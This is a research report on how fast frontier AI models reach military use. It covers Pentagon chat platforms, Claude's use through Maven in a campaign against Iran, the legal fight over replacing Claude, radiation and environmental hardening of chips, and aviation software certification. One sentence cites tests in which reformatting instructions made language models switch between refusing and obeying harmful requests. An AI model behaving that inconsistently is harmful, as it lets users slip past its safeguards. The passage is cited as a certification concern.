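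Still, eight weeks is very fast by the standards of military procurement. The table also suggests that forecasters should separate the delay in adding a new supplier from the delay in updating an established supplier's model. OpenAI took 29 weeks, or about seven months, to get onto the platform, while Google, which was already on it, took two months to update its model. If OpenAI's next updates are as quick, most of its initial delay will turn out to have been a one-off.

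All the 2026 cases are on an unclassified platform. In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes a plan to take GenAI.mil to levels 6 and 7. At the end of June, Stanley was still only "looking at" higher levels for the platform, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The same article repeats a report that GenAI.mil already hosts products at levels 6 and 7. Those products probably run on classified networks under other arrangements, since the Pentagon uses different suppliers and methods on different networks.

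### Having a model and using it

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that 1.7 million people, out of a workforce of about three million, had used GenAI.mil by September. Stanley said that over half of the workforce "have touched it", which could mean using it for daily work or asking it a single question. What people can do with a model also depends on the software around it, and GenAI.mil's software was some way behind that of commercial products.

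Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the platform's gaps in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it could not email the brief to anyone. It could read public sources and uploaded files, but not the office's shared folders. The platform could not produce a spreadsheet file, and it carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its API, which lets other programs call a model directly, often failed.

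In September another official said there was no API access and no way to build agents. The official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This is hard to reconcile with Schaeffer's account, or with the more than 100,000 agents that the Pentagon says its staff have built. Perhaps access varies between offices, or perhaps the official meant agents that work by themselves, which Schaeffer could not build either.

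These are two people's impressions, and the comparison of 20 minutes with four hours is anecdotal. But they point to a delay that the table doesn't show. The public could use the same model with memory, file access and working connections to other software, while military users had only some of these features. ChatGPT Mil likewise began with chat, files, projects and customised chatbots, and the Department of War announced "additional features sequenced over time". If what matters is the ability to hand a whole task to an agent, the entry lag should be measured until military users can do that, rather than until they first get chat access.

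Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI says ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection for combat use. But frontier models had already been used in a war by then, through a different system.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets, rank them and plan strikes, but people still decide what to hit. Staff used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

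S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks* (2026), an article about federal IT, gives the most specific figure for the system's workload. It reports that Maven "synchronized roughly 13,000 targets across 38 days", or about 340 a day. The article is a weak source, though the length and timing fit the Iran campaign. The figure is not a count of strikes that Claude planned, because staff do not necessarily strike every target they handle in Maven, and the figure does not show how many targets Claude had a part in. A language model might summarise reports on a target that an analyst or an image-recognition program had already found.

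Network use had quadrupled, and Stanley said his "only sleepless nights" over Maven came from the thought of running out of computing power. A separate Pentagon data platform took in dozens of new feeds during the operation, which he said let commanders receive information faster. Once a model is on a classified network, the size of the data centre and the connections to other systems can limit its use as much as approval does.

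Frontier AI had therefore reached the battlefield by early 2026, though only as decision support.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon was already trying to get rid of Claude while it was in use against Iran. The dispute began over a contract term. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The January memorandum required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days and to use models free of restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

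Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

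The work was not finished when the limit ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had moved "months ago", and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, nearly seven months after the order. He also thought it had been a mistake to rely on any single model, because the leading company changes often.

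Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success, and there are no published tests to compare with his claims.

Switching models took so long partly because the replacements also surely spent some time getting security approval for classified networks. But OpenAI's model was available fairly early. In an undated remark in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael said the department had deployed it "in the last few weeks" and would turn to Gemini next. The harder problem seems to have been that Claude was built into many systems, including those of other contractors. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so each team has to adapt its software and check the results again,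 which has little to do with certification.

Cloud access was not the obstacle either. In the second half of June, AWS (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.8 was available on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. The Pentagon was by then three months into removing Claude. Making a model available quickly does not help if the buyer and seller cannot agree on what it may do. Hegseth's memorandum made such a disagreement more likely by asking for both the newest models and unrestricted terms.

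The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

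The Washington ruling covers both the Pentagon's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. A contractor that builds a frontier model into a military product now has a reason to make the model easy to replace, even if the contractor never expects to upgrade it.

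## Qualifying the computer for heat, shock and radiation

GenAI.mil and Maven run on servers in cooled buildings with a steady power supply. A computer inside a vehicle, aircraft or missile must withstand heat, cold, shaking and uneven power, and one in orbit must withstand radiation as well. Qualifying a computer for these conditions probably adds months for most weapons, but the few that need radiation-hardened electronics may have to use a processor that is ten or twenty years old.

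### Heat, vibration and power

The usual American standard, MIL-STD-810, describes tests for conditions including temperature, humidity, vibration and shock. Each programme chooses how severe the tests should be, so a maker's claim to meet the standard means little until the buyer knows which tests the computer passed and at what severity.

Heat is a particular problem for AI because a busy processor adds its own heat to that of its surroundings. Equipment in a closed vehicle in the desert can reach about 71 °C before anyone switches it on. A sealed case keeps out dust but also stops a fan from drawing air through, and thin air at high altitude carries away less heat. Most processors slow down when they get too hot, which protects the computer but may make the model take too long to recognise a target.

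Vibration and shock crack solder joints and loosen plug-in parts. Their severity varies enormously between weapons. A shell fired from a howitzer accelerates at more than 10,000 times gravity, so a board that works in a drone may fail in an artillery shell.

Two more standards cover radio interference and electrical power. MIL-STD-461 limits the radio noise a computer gives off and sets how much it must tolerate from nearby radios and radars. MIL-STD-704 describes the power an aircraft supplies, which can briefly jump from 28 volts to 50 or drop out for a twentieth of a second. A computer with no stored energy would restart after a dropout and have to reload its model.

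The tests are fairly short. The basic procedures in MIL-STD-810 call for at least seven daily cycles of hot storage, three of hot operation and ten of humidity, and vibration usually takes hours. One unit could complete them all in about a month. Programmes seldom publish how long a whole campaign takes, but with time to book a laboratory, build fixtures and write up the results, two to four months seems a reasonable guess if nothing fails. If something does fail, a team may replace a weak connector in weeks, but an overheating processor may need a new circuit board and case, and the team then has to repeat every test that the change could affect. Such a redesign and the retesting could easily take another six months to a year.

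Suppliers do some of the qualification work in advance. In 2023 NVIDIA released an industrial version of its largest Orin module, with error-correcting memory and a rated range of −40 to 85 °C, about a year after the ordinary version. A weapons maker who waits for such a version starts with an older chip but is less likely to need a redesign.

Installing a new model on a qualified computer normally doesn't require new shock or radiation tests. It may require new heat tests, because a model that keeps the processor busier also makes it hotter. A careful team therefore runs the original heat tests at the highest load the computer can produce, whatever model it plans to install first.

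### What radiation does to a chip

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of computing in orbit, covers three kinds of radiation damage: accumulated dose, single-event effects and displacement damage.

Accumulated dose damages a chip over months or years. Passing particles leave electric charge in the chip's insulating layers, and the transistors eventually start to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. Modern chips tend to tolerate it better than old ones because their thinner insulating layers trap less charge.

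A single-event effect is caused by one particle, which leaves a trail of charge as it crosses the chip. If the trail runs through a memory cell, it can flip a bit, which engineers call an upset. An upset does no lasting damage to the chip, and writing the correct value back fixes the error. Latch-up is more dangerous because the particle opens an unintended path for current, which can burn out the chip unless a protection circuit cuts the power in time.

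Displacement damage occurs when particles knock atoms out of place in a chip's crystal. It wears out solar cells and camera sensors but generally matters less for processors and memory. It could still make a satellite that uses AI to spot missiles less accurate, because the model would receive worse images.

### Orbit and nuclear war

In orbit these effects occur naturally and gradually, but a nuclear explosion can deliver a large dose in a fraction of a second. Its gamma rays drive currents through every transistor on a chip at once, which overwhelms defences designed to repair one flipped bit at a time. Neutrons displace atoms in the chip, and the electromagnetic pulse causes surges in cables and antennas, over a very wide area if the explosion is high enough.

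One common defence is a detector that senses the gamma pulse from a nuclear explosion, shuts the electronics down for a moment and restarts them from protected memory. That works for a guidance program of a few megabytes, but an AI computer with many gigabytes of ordinary memory would have to reload its model, perhaps with only minutes of flight left.

Satellites need protection from natural radiation. Strategic missiles need protection from the radiation burst of other nuclear explosions, which they may have to fly near, but the natural dose hardly matters in a half-hour flight. Nuclear command posts and aircraft mainly need protection from the electromagnetic pulse, and shielding around fairly ordinary computers can often provide it. A satellite that must keep working through a nuclear war needs protection from both natural radiation and the burst.

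Nearly all drones and most aircraft don't need radiation-hardened computers. At high altitude, neutrons from cosmic rays flip some bits, but error-correcting memory corrects most of these errors. Drone makers can therefore use ordinary commercial boards, and radiation hardening causes long delays only for satellites, strategic missiles and nuclear command.

### Hardened processors

Radiation hardening means designing or selecting electronics to keep working under radiation. Designers may use larger transistors, add insulating layers or include several copies of the same circuit. These methods make chips bigger and slower, and few customers buy them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardened parts are several chip generations behind and too expensive for large-scale AI in orbit.

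The best-known radiation-hardened processor is the RAD750, released in 2001. It runs at up to 200 MHz and executes about 266 million instructions a second, according to Glitchwire's *NASA's HPSC processor tests 500x faster than current spaceflight computers*. The James Webb Space Telescope uses one at 118 MHz, TechTimes' *NASA's New RISC-V Space Chip Hits 500x Performance* reports. The telescope launched in December 2021, 20 years after the processor's release. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a widely used hardened computer for small satellites that supports only 2 megabytes of memory.

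NASA's intended successor is the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, or HPSC. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) chose the chipmaker Microchip as a partner in 2022, and Microchip launched the first devices in July 2024 (Microchip, 2024). Radiation, heat and shock tests began in February 2026 and were to last several months, according to NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026). TechTimes gives late 2026 as the target for finishing qualification and mentions a Moon landing in 2028. If those dates hold, the chip will take about six years to go from the choice of partner to a landing, including less than a year of testing.

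| Processor | Hardened? | Released | First flight | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750 | Yes | 2001 | 2005 | 256 megabytes on the Curiosity Mars rover | About 266 million instructions a second |
| HPSC | Yes | 2024 | Not yet | Depends on the board | 100 to 500 times current hardened chips |
| Jetson Orin | No | 2022 | In orbit by March 2026 | 4 to 64 gigabytes | Up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second |
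| NVIDIA H100 | No | 2022 | November 2025 | 80 gigabytes | About 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second |
| Kyber Galaxy (72 Rubin GPUs) | Commercial design adapted for space | Announced December 2026 | Planned for 2027 | 20.7 terabytes in the version for use on the ground | 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations a second |

The speeds are not strictly comparable, since an instruction on an old processor can do more than one 4-bit operation, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter much. Sources also interpret the figure for HPSC differently. JPL set out to make it 100 times as fast as current hardened computers and reports 500 times. Glitchwire takes this to mean that the chip beat its target fivefold, but TechTimes gives 100 times for ordinary code and 500 times for code that does the same operation on many numbers at once. AI mostly runs the second kind of code, so it benefits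 more.

Memory made for space has improved too. Teledyne e2v's *Rugged proven DDR4 memory portfolio supports all space orbits* dates the first radiation-tolerant DDR4, a standard type of computer memory, to 2021. Ordinary DDR4 went on sale about seven years earlier, in 2014. The largest radiation-tolerant part now holds 16 gigabytes. All About Circuits reports that it resists latch-up from particles with a linear energy transfer (the energy a particle deposits along its path) of up to 60 MeV·cm²/mg, a level few particles in space exceed.

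A part that size could hold Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, but the model would run slowly. Generating each word fragment requires reading the whole 7-gigabyte model, and one DDR4 channel moves roughly 20 gigabytes a second, so it would produce about three fragments a second at best. That might be fast enough for a satellite diagnosing its own faults, but hardly for anything urgent.

### How many upsets to expect

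The expected number of upsets a day is the daily rate per bit multiplied by the number of bits. At an illustrative rate of one upset per ten billion bits per day, a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters (560 billion bits) would average 56 upsets a day. A target detector with 10 million 8-bit parameters (80 million bits) would have one about every 125 days.

Upset rates measured in space have been thousands of times higher. Wang and colleagues cite about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day for memory chips on Jason-2, an ocean-monitoring satellite in the upper part of low Earth orbit. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (2015) reports 0.5 to 1.3 upsets a minute in two gigabits of memory on a spacecraft that observes the Sun from well outside Earth's magnetic field. That is 3.4 to 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day, which agrees well with the Jason-2 rate.

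| Rate per bit per day | 70 billion parameters | 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (illustrative) | 56 a day | 1 in 125 days |
| 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ (Jason-2) | About 270,000 a day | About 38 a day |
| 3.4 to 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ (SOHO) | About 190,000 to 490,000 a day | About 27 to 70 a day |

These spacecraft launched in 2008 and 1995 with the memory of their time. A bit in a modern chip is a much smaller target, so its error rate is probably far lower. The best evidence is Google's radiation test of its own AI chip, the TPU. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip's memory had one uncorrectable error for every 44 rads. At the 150 rads a year that the team expects in its chosen orbit, a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory would have about 3.4 such errors a year.

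They could not count the errors that the memory corrected. If the memory had failed to correct one upset in 20, the total rate would be a little under one in a trillion per bit per day, and the 70-billion-parameter model would suffer an upset every two or three days. The one in 20 is a guess and could be badly wrong. Still, the estimates for this one model run from less than one upset a day to hundreds of thousands, so a forecaster should look for tests of the actual memory and distrust any generic rate.

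The effect of an upset also depends on where it occurs. Wang and colleagues found that image-recognition models were much more sensitive to flipped bits in their early layers than in later ones. A single flip can cause a serious mistake or none at all. Either way, the program usually keeps running, because the computer does the same calculations with a wrong number in them.

### Correcting the errors

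Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that identify which bit flipped. SOHO's memory corrects one flipped bit in each 16-bit word, and a routine called scrubbing reads and repairs the whole memory every 29 minutes. At one flip a minute, about 29 bits flip between repairs, spread over 134 million words, so two would land in the same word only about once in 18 years. During a solar storm with ten times as many flips, these double errors would be a hundred times as frequent, or about one every two months if the storm lasted that long.

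That calculation assumes that each particle flips one bit. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that more than 5 per cent of radiation errors affect several neighbouring memory cells. SOHO's designers avoided the problem by storing each bit of a word on a different chip. Commercial memory may offer less protection. Repairing one bit in every 8-bit byte also takes five extra bits, or 62.5 per cent more memory, though longer words need proportionately fewer extra bits.

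An AI model is easier to protect than most data in one respect. Its parameters do not change while it runs, so the satellite can keep a clean copy in protected storage and reload it regularly. But error correction in memory does not correct mistakes made inside the processor.

Engineers use redundancy to handle those errors. Three processors do the same calculation, and the system uses the majority answer. SpaceX has used three processors in each of 18 units on its spacecraft, according to Wang and colleagues, who note that a small satellite can seldom spare the power. DDC, which makes the computers on the European star-mapping satellite Gaia, reports that such methods corrected all the upsets it analysed, with no effect on the mission.

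Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper system, RedNet, which limits how far a wrong number can spread through a model and lets the model produce its output early, before the error reaches more layers. In an emulator that injected realistic errors, RedNet almost eliminated their effect on results and made the model 8 to 33 per cent faster. The experiments used image models far smaller than a frontier model, so it is unclear whether RedNet would work for a language model.

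### Ordinary chips under a beam

Google's test was part of Project Suncatcher, its plan for data centres in orbit. At a laboratory in California, the team exposed a Trillium TPU and its host server to a proton beam while running memory tests, calculations and a language-type model on them. At its strongest, the beam could deliver in 45 seconds the 750 rads expected over five years.

Accumulated dose was not much of a problem. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, nearly three times what the mission requires, and one chip took 15,000 rads without permanent failure from dose. Silent errors, in which the model gave a wrong result without warning, were more frequent, occurring about once every 17 rads, or about nine times a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that this is one in three million answers if the chip gives one a second. They consider that rate acceptable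 for running a model but not yet for training one, where an error can carry over into later steps.

One silent error every six weeks may well be acceptable for a satellite that sorts weather images, but the operator of one that reports missile launches would surely want a second chip to check the answer. The test also covers only one orbit with fairly low radiation, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. It used only protons, not heavier particles, which are rarer in space but more likely to cause latch-up.

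*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports a radiation test of a commercial AMD chip that was sorting images. Radiation stopped the program seven times. In two other cases the program kept running but gave wrong answers, and in one of these it put 39 images in a row into the same wrong category. The answers still arrived at the normal speed, and the monitoring software detected no problem. A satellite therefore needs to check its model on images with known answers to catch such errors.

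Smaller chips have had mixed results. According to *Space AI* (2025), NVIDIA's Jetson Nano kept working under moderate doses but lost some performance.

### Ordinary chips in orbit

The startup Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, in November 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* says the main aim was to test whether such a chip could work reliably despite vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling. Starcloud says that within a month it had run a version of Google's Gemini and trained a very small language model. Futurum Group's *Will Starcloud’s Orbital Data Centers Solve NVIDIA’s Terrestrial Energy Crisis?* adds that the chip never caused a failed restart, but gives no data. The evidence comes from one chip on one satellite, and the company has a product to sell. The launch does show that a processor can go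 from the market to orbit in about three years, compared with 20 years for the processor on the Webb telescope.

Kepler, a satellite communications company, brought 40 Jetson Orin modules on ten satellites into service in March 2026, according to Sacra's *Kepler and Axiom Normalize Orbital Procurement*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. Those satellites launched in May 2025, only weeks after Alibaba released Qwen3, so the operators almost certainly uploaded the model after launch.

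That makes the age of the model partly independent of the age of the satellite, but large models take much longer to upload. Over a 10-megabit-per-second radio link, a 10-million-parameter detector takes 8 seconds to send, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes over 15 hours. A satellite in low orbit is in view of a ground station for about ten minutes per pass, so the large model would need more than 90 passes.

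The most ambitious plan is NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 1 December. It puts 72 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs into a satellite, with a third of the mass and volume of the ground version. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that NVIDIA redesigned the system with SpaceX, and *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch date. If its memory is similar to the ground version's, it could hold DeepSeek's 800-gigabyte model many times over. A frontier model could then run in orbit on hardware only about a year old. But nobody has flown the system yet, and none of these projects tests a chip against a nuclear burst.

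### Satellites that last five years

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, takes a different approach to reliability by building a network of at least 300 to 500 small satellites in low orbit to relay data and track missiles. GAO puts the cost at nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029 and notes that each satellite needs replacing about every five years. A short life reduces the radiation dose each satellite accumulates, and having many satellites makes each failure less serious. Both make commercial chips easier to justify, though a short-lived satellite can still contain hardened parts.

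Replacing satellites more often also keeps their hardware newer. If a chip is four years old at launch, its average age in service is 6.5 years on a satellite that lasts five years and 11.5 years on one that lasts 15.

SDA has launched its new batches of satellites, called tranches, more slowly than planned. Ten satellites of the first tranche reached orbit in April 2023 and 13 in September, according to Albon (2023), in *Space Development Agency launches 13 satellites on SpaceX rocket*. The last four followed in February 2024. The next tranche, Tranche 1, has 158 satellites and was due to start launching in September 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation* reports that supply problems delayed its first launch by a year. The first launches of the two tranches were therefore 29 months apart.

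SDA then stopped launching after two missions because of faults in orbit. *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the satellites' temperatures did not match predictions and that they had trouble contacting ground stations and problems with their propulsion systems. Launches resumed in July 2026. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the new satellites were getting through their checks much faster. A fourth launch followed on 10 October (Turner, 2026, *SpaceX Launches 21 Satellites in Vandenberg Launch After Delay*). SDA expects to start launching Tranche 2 in fiscal year 2027, which began that month.

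Radiation was not among the reported causes of delay. Avoiding hardened chips saves time, but a satellite maker still has to get the supplies, cooling and propulsion right.

SDA's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, told reporters that "we expect to take hits and be able to continue the mission", according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026). Having many satellites is a good defence against missiles that destroy them one at a time, and against random chip failures. It helps much less against a nuclear explosion in space, which can leave radiation trapped around the Earth for months or years. After the American test Starfish Prime in 1962, about a third of the satellites then in low orbit failed or were damaged. If such an explosion raised the radiation dose in Google's chosen orbit tenfold (an invented figure), every satellite there would take about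 16 months to reach the dose at which the TPU's memory began to malfunction.

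## Certifying software that can crash an aircraft

Hardware qualification establishes that a computer will survive in an aircraft, but someone also has to establish that its software will not crash the aircraft. The procedure for conventional software is slow but well understood. Regulators and industry are still working out a procedure for neural networks, and so far they have made progress only on functions whose failure would do limited harm. There is no accepted civil route yet for approving a frontier model to fly an aircraft.

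### From a hazard to a line of code

Civil aviation has the most developed rules, and military authorities borrow from them. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list everything the aircraft's systems do, such as moving the rudder or displaying the altitude, and work out what would happen if each one failed or did the wrong thing. The worst plausible result determines the software's design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety.

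The required assurance level depends on how people use the software. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider a hypothetical neural network that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. If it reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it needs only level D. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it, it needs level C. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, the same network would need level A or B.

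The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Many of them concern traceability. Engineers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones and write code to meet those. They also keep a record that links every requirement to its code and tests, in both directions. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement behind it and find lines that have none, which may do something nobody asked for.

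Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft is below 10 feet. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test in which the software allows reverse thrust is enough. Level B also requires a second test in which the software blocks it. Level A requires the team to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations. Real flight software has many thousands of such decisions, so this testing is expensive.

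*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no known crash of a commercial aircraft due to a failure of software certified under the standard. That depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software that pushed the nose down did roughly what its requirements described. The requirements were wrong because Boeing's hazard analysis had underestimated what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered the software, and tracing code to requirements does not catch that kind of error.

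### Why nobody can simply test for long enough

For a catastrophic failure, such as the loss of flight control, the usual limit on a large civil aircraft is one per billion flight hours. If flight testing could demonstrate that the software met this limit, the way it was written would hardly matter.

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of flying T hours without one is e^(−rT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the failure-free run has to be so long that software with a rate of r would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

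e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

Showing by flight testing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would need 6,000 years to fly that many.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual software level | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
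| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6,000 years |

If one failure occurs, the total for the last row rises to about 9,500 years. Any significant change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier hours belong to a different program.

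Two papers made this argument in 1993, and it still holds. Butler and Finelli also examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find errors, but this still takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose the output by majority vote. That works only if the versions rarely fail together, and establishing that would also take an impractical amount of testing.

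Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that combining tests, analysis of the design and a record of good engineering supports a stronger claim of reliability than any of these alone, but still not a claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion per hour. A long run without failures also gives limited assurance. If all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even.

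Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, could now get through 3 billion hours of simulated flight in about four months. But the result would be only as good as the simulator, which would have to reproduce the rare combinations of weather, faults and human error that cause accidents, and nobody can check that it does so to one part in a billion.

DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Certification instead relies on evidence about how people built the software: reviews, traceability, coverage, independent checks and strict version control. Mathematical proof is another, stronger kind of evidence. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson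 and Butler, argues that life-critical software needs it, but that a proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. For level A, the claim of one in a billion is a judgment that careful work leaves very few dangerous errors.

### Why a neural network fits badly

Much of this other evidence is unavailable for a neural network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews the objectives of DO-178C and identifies which ones pose problems.

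The first is traceability. A programmer writes a line of code to meet a particular requirement, but a training algorithm sets all of a network's parameters together. A requirement to recognise a sign from 75 metres away doesn't correspond to any particular parameter, and every parameter also affects other behaviour.

A team could also meet the structural coverage objective for a neural network while learning almost nothing about how it behaves. Conventional code has many branches, and each test follows one path through them. A network does the same multiplications and additions for nearly every input, so one test can run all of its code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved 100 per cent coverage.

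A network can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. If it was trained on clean signs in daylight, it still produces an answer for a sign half covered in snow, and that answer may be wrong but look just as confident. Engineers can define the conditions in which the network should work, collect data from all of them and block its output elsewhere, but they can't easily show that the data cover everything that matters within those conditions.

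*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes another problem, which arises at installation. Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, and the conversion may change the network's answers slightly. European guidance calls for them to show that it has not made the model worse. If they later change the onboard computer, they have to work out which evidence to redo. The problem matters for weapons because onboard models often need compressing to fit.

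At level D most of these difficulties disappear, because the standard sets no objectives for detailed requirements or structural coverage at that level. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of detailed requirements, from which programmers write fairly simple code. The team then tests the whole against ordinary written requirements. In the sign-reading study, the team met the level D objectives they considered with a final set of 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones. The network had to detect 95 per cent of signs, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily. Missing one sign in 20 may be tolerable in an aid for a pilot who is looking out of the window, but it is far less reliable than one failure in a billion hours.

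### What a frontier model adds

A frontier model has all of these problems and several more, most obviously its size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 megabytes as the memory of a current flight management computer. DeepSeek's model takes up about 1,600 times as much. A computer with more memory would solve that problem, but the model's size also rules out most mathematical proof. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons, the simple units that make up a network, and a frontier model has vastly more.

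A frontier model's inputs are also open-ended. Engineers can define a range of airspeeds and test across it, but they cannot do the same for everything someone might type or a camera might record. Levy and Perl cite tests in which small changes in the format of an instruction made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Flight software that sensitive to formatting would not be certified at any serious level.

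The buyer of a closed model also lacks records of how the model was developed. Under European guidance, an applicant is expected to trace each version of a model from the raw data through training to the final product. AI companies don't publish that information, and even they probably couldn't show that trillions of words of training data suit a particular aircraft.

Replacing models frequently makes testing even less useful. If a new model arrives every four months, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft can fly about 167,000 hours with each one. Even with no failures, that would support a claim of at most one failure per 56,000 hours or so, a rate about 18,000 times higher than one per billion hours. Companies release new models because they behave differently from the old ones, and evidence from an old model helps only if the new one behaves similarly.

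Continued learning and randomness are less serious worries with frontier models. Regulators do not want a safety-related model to keep learning in flight, and a frontier model's parameters normally stay fixed until someone installs a new version. Developers can also switch off most of the deliberate randomness in its answers.

A more promising route is to have a frontier model help write conventional flight software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says an AI tool may not need its own approval if people check all its output fully and independently. The code then goes through the DO-178C process like any other code. This could shorten development considerably.

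### The standard that has not appeared

In 2019 two standards bodies, the American-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to fill the gap in standards for machine learning. Its main planned product is a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft adds a process for choosing data, training a model and checking the trained model, and connects this process to the existing software and hardware standards. The committee hopes that American and European regulators will accept the new standard, as they did DO-178C.

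The committee published a statement of the problems in April 2021, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft standard to public comment in August 2025. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) reported that the target had moved to the third quarter by April 2026. The standard still had not appeared in early December 2026, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December.

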